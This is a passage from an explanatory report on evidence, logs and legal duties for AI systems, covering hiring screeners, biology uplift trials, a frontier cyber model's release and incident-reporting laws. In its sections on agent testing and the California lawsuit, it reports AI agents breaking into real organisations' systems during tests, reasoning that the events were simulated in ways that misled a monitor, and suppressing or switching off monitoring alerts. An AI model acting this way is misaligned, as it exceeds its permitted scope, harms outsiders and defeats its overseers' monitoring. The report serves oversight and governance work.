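Logs wouldn't fix everything that went wrong in New York, though. Employers would still decide whether the law covered them, and an agency that overlooked 16 problems in published summaries might overlook them in raw data too. Legislators elsewhere have tended to choose one record or the other. Draft rules in Illinois would make employers keep records of their AI use for four years but wouldn't require audits. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU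 classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires automatic record-keeping. In October 2026, the New York department that enforces Local Law 144 proposed a rule that would make companies keep logs of customers' conversations with service chatbots for three years. If it can ask for logs of a conversation about a refund, it seems reasonable to ask for similar records of job applications.

### The objection to recording people's sex or ethnic group

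A log that includes applicants' ethnic group could leak, or a manager could use it to discriminate. Applicants may reasonably not want to share their ethnic group with a company that is about to judge them. Wright and colleagues cite research in which diversity statements persuaded minority applicants to reveal information that then led to biased decisions.

Not collecting applicants' protected traits makes bias harder to check and doesn't stop the screener from discriminating. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that a tool can discriminate through proxies such as graduation year, zip code or gaps in employment without receiving the protected trait.

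Other options keep some ability to check. Nobody seems to have compared them for a hiring screener, so their strengths and limits here come from reasoning:

| Alternative | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a random sample of applicants | Most applicants never have to answer | People who refuse may differ from those who answer |
| Guess the group from names or addresses | Nobody has to answer | Wrong guesses make the gap look smaller |
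| Submit invented pairs of applications that differ in one trait | Uses no real person's data | Tests only the traits that someone thought to vary |
| Let an outside body hold the answers and return only totals | The employer never sees an individual's answer | Totals for very small groups can still identify people |

The second option can hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose the groups are the same size and the guesses are wrong for 20% of men and 20% of women. True selection rates of 20% for men and 14% for women would then appear as 18.8% and 15.2%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's would rise from 0.70 to 0.81, so the screener would appear to pass. The employer would also need about 1,700 applicants per group, instead of 610, for the same chance of detecting the gap.

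Sampling is more attractive for a large vendor than for a small employer. A vendor with 50,000 applicants could ask about 2,440 and, if half answered, have responses from 610 men and 610 women. A small employer would have to ask almost all of its applicants.

Hiding the totals for small groups protects privacy but makes harm to the people in them harder to detect. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, mainly because small samples give unreliable results. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20% of ratios under this rule, most of them for indigenous groups. An outside body could combine data from several years or employers until a group was large enough to report, though this would delay the results and could hide a problem at one employer.

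For most employers, the best choice is probably to ask every applicant, make the answer voluntary, and store it where neither the screener nor the recruiter can see it. An auditor would link the answers to the scores and report only totals, with a range to account for applicants who didn't answer. The sepsis alarm raises less of a privacy concern, because hospitals often hold this information already. Dutta and colleagues took patients' race and ethnicity from existing records, but race was unknown for 14% of patients, so the hospital should report a range too.

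## What comes first when the harm could be a single severe event?

An employer can learn from its first thousand applicants that its hiring screener is unfair, and then fix it. This approach doesn't work for a biological attack, or a cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals, because the first case may already be a disaster.

In the earlier arithmetic, evaluations ranked above logs when harm was irreversible. For frontier models, the right order also depends on who could cause the event and whether the developer could still step in.

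| Situation | What has to exist first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could misuse a model that runs on the developer's servers | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards, with a threshold that can stop the release | A log made afterwards can't undo the event |
| The developer wants to publish the model's weights | Nearly all the evidence it will ever rely on | It can't recall the weights or log how people use them |
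| An agent could do harm while someone is testing it | An approved scope of action, and a log that someone reviews during the test | The test itself exposes outsiders to the agent |

These orders are based on reasoning, as nobody seems to have compared them with others. Several incidents in 2026 do support the order for agents.

### Misuse and the laboratory trial

For misuse, the developer first needs to know how much help, or "uplift", the model would give someone who wanted to do harm. Knowledge tests used to give a quick answer, because a model that knew less than the experts probably couldn't help much. This approach stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article for METR (2026) by an organiser of a trial that tried to measure uplift directly.

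*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, while the other could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that represent parts of the work of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

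The trial can't show that the models didn't help. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter, or multiplying it by 2.6. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the upper end of the interval implies a rate of about 17% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

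Even the direction of the effect is unclear. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence and 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task of this kind. People with models also got further through most of the intermediate steps.

The trial does suggest that the work is hard. Four of 77 novices using models succeeded, so the true completion rate for novices like these, with those models, is probably below about 13%. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27% with models and 12% without. The 27% forecast was clearly too high, but they also expected models to raise the rate by a factor of 2.25, and the interval doesn't exclude that.

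Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users or newer models might do more. The trial also provides no evidence about experts, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

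No published laboratory trial seems to have tested models from 2026. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relies on the 153-person trial for its evidence on novices in this kind of lab work. It contrasts the trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, in which access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible, since a novice may get a correct answer and still lack the manual skill to use it. A computer test is much closer to a real attack when the threat is a cyberattack, because the attacker needs no laboratory skill.

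#### Using a trial as a threshold

An approver who bases a stop threshold on a trial has to choose the size of effect that would stop the release, then recruit enough people to detect it. If she would stop the release because models doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. That is more than four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had.

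Few developers could do this before every release. According to the METR article, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The article proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests developers run on each model are still a good guide. This seems a sensible compromise for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial has worrying results.

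Live logs can also help prevent misuse. Preparing an attack may take weeks, and a developer who notices suspicious requests can close the account before the attack happens. But a careful attacker could make each request look harmless, so a developer would be unwise to release a dangerous model with logs as the only safeguard.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows this order in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It acted before it was certain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company required monitoring from that date whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and that many workloads stayed paused until they met a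 higher security standard.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI says a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

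The capability tests came early enough to change what OpenAI did, which is the main reason to put them first. However, crossing the threshold led to more safeguards and a delay, not cancellation. OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough.

The published figures for Astra show why one safeguard wouldn't have been enough. In tests where people or software tried to get around its rules on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would still have about an even chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI has further filters behind the model's refusals, so 8.5% isn't the system's overall failure rate. An approver needs to know how often the whole system fails against attackers who keep trying.

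Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that stronger safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. The sign-off record should include an estimate of how often this happens, because an approver under pressure from annoyed customers may later want to loosen the safeguards.

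### Open weights

METR's proposal for trials twice a year assumes that a developer can act on a bad result. It excludes releases that nobody can roll back, such as publishing a model's weights.

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that the tests missed, and each month the model is available there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses that capability to cause a disaster. (These numbers are invented.) If the model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer discovers the problem and withdraws the model after six months, the total chance of disaster is about 0.6%. If the weights are public and people keep using them for five years, it is about 5.8%. To keep the overall risk the same, the chance that the tests missed something would have to be roughly ten times lower for the open release.

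The developer also has fewer kinds of evidence to choose from. People with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and can run it without the developer's filters, so tests of those safeguards provide little reassurance. The evaluators should instead retrain the model, give it good tools, and test the most dangerous version a skilled user could make. If the developer is relying on someone else's controls, such as suppliers checking who buys hazardous materials, the sign-off record has to list that as an assumption.

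An expiry date or a revoked approval does not affect people who already have the weights, so the approver has to make sure every important condition is met before she signs.

A developer can get some evidence from real use by offering the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. The logs may reveal abilities that the tests missed. They will be less useful for predicting misuse, because people who intend harm have good reason to wait for an unmonitored copy.

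Developers can still have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can study an open model more thoroughly, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it analysed its logs after the July break-in. For a model far below any dangerous threshold, those benefits may easily justify the release. Release is much harder to justify near a threshold, where a modest error in the tests could matter and the developer would have no way to correct it.

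### Agents that can act during the test

Putting evaluations first creates a problem when the system is an agent. To find out whether it will do something harmful, evaluators have to give it tools and watch what it does. If the test environment isn't secure, the evaluation can cause the harm it was meant to detect.

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication hadn't noticed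 the activity.

Anthropic had the transcripts all along. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest of these incidents, from April, went undetected for about three months. The office also pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair, since the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement.

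Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that evaluations were the gap in the company's monitoring. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that the full search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

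The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. These figures aren't reliable failure rates, because some later runs used material that an earlier one had left behind. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It found no evidence of lasting harm.

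Here the agents had internet access because the institute had deliberately allowed it, as it usually did for cyber tests. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary before. The institute admits it was too slow to reconsider this as models became more capable.

How quickly each organisation found out seems to have depended mostly on whether anyone was watching. The institute's general security monitoring raised an alarm within about three days of the first action, and staff stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI took about a week, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic took months. The institute considers its response too slow because the monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test as it ran. It is now adding monitoring that can block an action immediately.

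Before outside testers run a cyber test on an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, write down what is in and out of scope, and arrange live monitoring that can end the run and alert a person. It also wants limits phrased as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

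The monitor should check the agent's actions as well as its stated reasoning. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement because it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the ones designed to block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as simulated.

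### Three gates for the coding agent

The company behind the coding agent can apply this by making three decisions instead of one. Each decision has its own records and readers, and the agent doesn't move to the next stage until someone has read those records.

| Gate | Records required | Who reads them |
|---|---|---|
| First test with tools | Signed scope of action; proof that the test network is sealed; a working live log and a way to stop the run | A security engineer beforehand, and an engineer on duty during the test |
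| Internal use | Reviewed transcripts of every test run; capability and behaviour results against the thresholds; a list of the systems and passwords the agent can reach | The head of security, an executive who isn't responsible for the launch, and preferably an outside assessor |
| Public release | Safeguard tests; logs from internal use; the safety case; limits on access; a plan for withdrawing the agent | The chief technology officer, who approves the release, then regulators and customers in summary |

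#### First test with tools

The scope has to be ready before the 300 clean-up tasks start on 16 March. It can fit on one page. It might list the copied servers the agent may change, forbid any other connection, and tell the agent to stop and report if it can't finish a task. The security engineer then checks from inside the test network that nothing outside is reachable. She shouldn't rely on a supplier's word for this, given what happened to Anthropic.

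It makes sense for a person to watch the first run before the other 299 start. The test in which the agent tries to reach the backups needs a separate scope and closer supervision, because it involves telling the agent to attack something.

OpenAI estimates that its live monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, though this varies a lot. The added cost is small for 300 runs but major for a developer that trains and tests models constantly, which may help explain why companies didn't monitor everything before the summer of 2026.

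#### Internal use

An agent can cause harm before release, while only the company's own staff are using it. They will give it real passwords and real data, perhaps with fewer restrictions than a customer would. The agent may destroy the company's records or reach a customer through the company's network.

The people who read the records at this gate therefore need enough independence to refuse. An outside assessor can help, depending on the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic has since given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and they can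 publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

A reviewer with better access may still disagree with the developer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger from models that speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. The coding company can avoid some disputes like this by using thresholds based on counts, such as no destructive commands in 300 tasks. For other disputes, it should decide in advance whose view prevails.

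#### Public release

By the time of release, the company has logs from internal use, which are its first evidence of how the agent handles real work. Release adds the risk that some customers will try to use the agent against other people, so the safeguard tests have to include deliberate misuse as well as honest mistakes. If the agent is good at breaking into networks, the company could follow OpenAI's example and offer that ability only to customers it has checked.

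A new version should go back to the first gate even if its tools are the same, because the earlier proof that the test network was sealed came from testing it with a weaker agent.

### Can anyone test for such rare harms?

A serious objection to putting evaluations first for misuse is that catastrophes are so rare that no practical number of clean runs can show that one won't happen. The largest laboratory trial was also inconclusive about whether models help or hinder novices. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, adds that studies of uplift are too slow, expensive and ethically limited to replace tests of the models themselves. Refusal tests are quick to run, but they measure something less directly related to the harm.

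The objection is strongest against using a clean result as reassurance. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the test flags the model, that chance rises to 60%. If the result is clean, it falls only to 10%, which is still far too high when the harm could be catastrophic. A company that would hold back the model without a test should still hold it back after this clean result.

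But most companies plan to release their models unless something stops them, and even a mediocre test can stop a release. A capability test checks whether a model can do something that a catastrophe would require, so it doesn't have to estimate how often catastrophes happen. One convincing demonstration may be enough. OpenAI's testers saw Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, so they didn't need to know how many attackers would try the same.

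Anthropic's experience is harder to answer, because its audits before release gave no warning of the behaviour in the July incidents. Nobody had thought to test that kind of situation, but the behaviour was common enough to measure. When Anthropic later simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulations predict real behaviour, and expects that other gaps remain. More runs of the existing tests wouldn't have found the problem, so for agents the company needs secure containment however good the results look.

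For misuse, the best response is probably to trigger safeguards once a dangerous capability can no longer be ruled out, rather than waiting for tests to prove it. If proof is required, a model can go without safeguards because its tests were weak. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could no longer rule the capability out, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. Under that rule, a weak test leads to more caution. The METR article likewise advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because good filters take months to build.

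A drawback of this rule is that, as models improve, testers may be unable to rule out a dangerous capability in any of them. The threshold would then stop distinguishing one model from another, and legitimate users would face restrictions because of capabilities that nobody had ruled out. Developers can limit this problem with better tests, which gives them a commercial reason to pay for trials that take too long to finish before any single release.

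## Which records do laws and safety standards require, and how do the duties grow with the harm?

Developers can loosen thresholds they set themselves, but laws and safety standards give them less freedom. Most of these rules require more evidence as the possible harm grows, though they measure the harm in different ways. The EU's AI Act bases its requirements mainly on what people use a system for, and American state laws on how much computing power went into the model. Two older government schemes use how bad the damage could be and whether anyone could prevent it.

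### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, which covers the hiring screener. The Act also covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. That probably includes the sepsis alarm, since EU law treats this kind of software as a medical device. The coding agent fits neither group unless a customer uses it for something like running a power grid. This part of the Act therefore imposes the fewest duties for the coding agent, even though it could do great damage in a single event.

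Article 9 requires the screener's vendor to manage risks throughout the system's life and, before selling it, to test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 11 requires the vendor to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, including test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The vendor must also sign a declaration that the system complies with the Act. The declaration is the closest the Act comes to a sign-off record, but the vendor doesn't have to mention who objected.

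The rule on logs, given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is much shorter. It requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale. The rule lists required fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. So the screener's vendor has to work out for itself which events matter. A log of scores and times might pass a quick inspection even if nobody could use it to compare men with women.

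Both the vendor and the employer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. The vendor must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Five years after launch, an investigator could therefore read the signed test reports but find no logs of how the screener assessed its first applicants.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the system fairer.

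### The unfinished logging standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft that went to national standards bodies for comment in May.

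As of December 2026, neither seems to have come out in final form. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft, the last stage before publication. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still had it at that stage in September. The German standards body DIN already gives it a 2026 number on its *Artificial intelligence* project page, so publication may be close. The European adoption will take longer. In January, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page listed a publication date of 14 June 2027, which would leave the screener's vendor less than six months before its duties begin.

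Until the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, following that standard creates no legal presumption that the system complies. But the vendor shouldn't wait for the citation, since it can't recover events it didn't record. It can use the draft standards as a guide and save more events than it expects to need.

### What frontier developers have to produce

The AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, in force since 2 August 2025. The EU's Code of Practice, published the month before, offers developers a voluntary way to meet them. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a framework that defines risk levels and when a risk is acceptable. The developer also gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, it argues that the model's risks are acceptable and provides evaluation results with random samples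 of inputs and outputs. In some cases the developer can submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

This makes the Model Report similar to a safety case. An official can use the samples to see what a typical run looked like, but probably not to find rare behaviour.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer of such a model has over $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. Cal OES (2025), the state's emergency services office, lists the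 law as in force from 1 January 2026.

Because the developer must follow its own framework, a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publish. If claims like this succeed, developers may start writing vaguer frameworks.

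New York's RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote it, is very similar to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor wanted the two aligned. Once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts.

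Illinois has gone further and is the first state to make these developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the audits become compulsory only a year later. Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, although the developer may stop them from taking notes or copies. The developer can't make their fee depend on the result. The auditors assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power, and the lead auditor signs the report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

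The audit tests compliance with duties that the developer's own framework largely defines, so a company with lax thresholds could pass by following them. Still, someone outside the launch team would have to check whether the framework affects decisions, which never happened with the Nimrod safety case.

None of the three state laws lists a log among the required records. Their rules on reporting incidents are hard to meet without one.

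### How an incident deadline sets the speed of a search

Most deadlines depend on the kind of harm:

| Rule | Kind of incident | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
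| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU allows more time to report a death than a power failure, perhaps because a fast report is most useful while the authorities can still limit the damage. The states' 24-hour rule fits this explanation, since it applies to a danger that hasn't yet killed anyone.

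When the deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. In California, it runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, it runs from when the developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, and New York's law has similar wording. A developer that had those facts in its alert queue on Friday might struggle to argue that the deadline ran from Monday, when a manager read them.

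Suppose the coding agent's developer has D hours to report, needs W hours to check and write the report, and expects to run k searches of its logs one after another. Each search can then take at most

(D − W)/k hours.

Five searches seem realistic. The engineers find the command that did the damage, look for it on other customers' machines, check which versions issued it, see who approved it and look for the first occurrence. (The numbers here are invented.)

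| Deadline | Time to check and write | Longest each of five searches can take |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 48 hours | about 62 hours |
| 72 hours | 24 hours | about 10 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | about 2.4 hours |

A company could meet the 15-day deadline with logs in cold storage that take two days to retrieve, but it would miss the other two. To meet the 24-hour deadline, it needs recent logs that engineers can search by command, version and time without copying them first. The deadlines count every hour, not just working hours, so the 72 hours may include a whole weekend.

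The first incident report can be short. New York and Illinois ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and the developer can correct the report later. The date could have been hard to establish precisely for OpenAI's agents because their transcripts didn't record the times of individual actions. Before release, a developer could invent an incident and time how long its engineers take to write those three items.

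#### Incidents that don't count

The states' short deadlines apply to very few events. California's definition of a critical safety incident, which the other two states repeat almost word for word, has four parts. The first two are theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

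The July break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so at most the last part of the definition could have applied. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this gap a mistake. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere. The definition has already spread to two more states. A developer that recorded only legally reportable incidents would leave out nearly all the early warnings and so have little to learn from.

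### Two schemes that tie evidence to severity

The frontier laws set duties by thresholds of computing power and revenue, so a developer just below a threshold has far fewer duties than one just above it. Engineers in other fields have used finer scales for years.

#### MIL-STD-882E

Most risk methods combine severity with probability. For software, MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, because nobody can reliably estimate from past data how often software will fail.

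Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic failure could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, while a critical one could cost between $1 million and $10 million. Together, severity and control give an index from 1 to 4, where 1 requires the most work:

| The software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with no chance for anyone to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
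| Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs someone else to complete the action, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only informs people, who don't need to act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At index 4, the team runs safety tests. At index 3, the tests must be in-depth, and the team also analyses the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Software with no effect on safety needs none of this.

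The company can use the table even though the standard wasn't written for coding agents. Suppose the agent could delete a customer's billing database, causing a $3 million loss, which the standard classes as critical. If the agent can do this alone, its index is 1. If a separate permission system can block the command in time, the index is 2. For a failure that could kill someone, the index would stay at 1 even with that safeguard, so the company would have to do the full analysis.

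If a team leaves out work required at index 1, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as high, and a senior official must decide whether to accept that risk. At index 2, the same omission counts as a serious risk. This rule is probably the standard's most useful idea for AI, because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads code. The company could analyse its permission system fully, but it would have to record the model as a high or serious risk, however many tests the agent had passed. Even 300 clean runs only put the failure rate below about 1%.

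#### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, a department answers a long questionnaire and publishes the results. The score puts the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval to operate |
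|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little, brief and reversible | None | The system may | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system may | None |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board |

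The department has to publish the peer review, or a plain summary of it, before the system goes live. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

If a department used the hiring screener to fill its own jobs, the screener might reach Level III, since losing out on a job can affect someone for years. At that level, the screener would be unacceptable as built, because it rejects people before a recruiter opens their applications. The department would have to redesign it or give the final decision to a person.

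A small difference in the score can change the level. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for consultation, testing and other precautions gets 15% off its impact score. A screener that scored 55% would drop to about 47%, which is Level II, and could keep rejecting people automatically. Rewarding precautions makes sense, but good paperwork doesn't make a rejection easier to reverse. A reviewer should therefore ask for the score before the discount.

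### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who it binds | Main records required | Due before release? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Providers; deployers for some duties, such as keeping logs | Risk management records, technical documentation, automatic logs, signed declaration | Yes, except logs of live use | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | The same | The same | The same | 2 August 2028 |
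| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | Framework, Model Report, incident reports | Yes, though the full report can sometimes follow | Published July 2025; related duties apply from 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | Transparency report by release | 1 January 2026 |
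| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Transparency report by release; statement before operating | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit report | Transparency report by release; statement before operating | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| MIL-STD-882E | US defence programmes and contractors whose contracts include it | Hazard records, analysis and tests by index, acceptance of risk | Yes, before exposing people or equipment to the hazard | May 2012 |
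| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Impact assessment; peer review and approval by level | Yes | April 2019, with compliance required from April 2020 |

New York City's yearly bias audit for hiring tools also belongs with these duties.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A company's records can matter in court even when no AI law required them. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, using the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested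 them in a flawed environment.

No court has ruled on these claims. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published.

Some of the state's material comes from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents are not confirmed attacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

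If the case depends on what was foreseeable, the court will want to know who saw which warning and what they did about it. The alert of 27 June and the advice that the run didn't need to stop could matter a great deal. OpenAI might use the same records to show that its staff investigated and honestly misjudged the danger.

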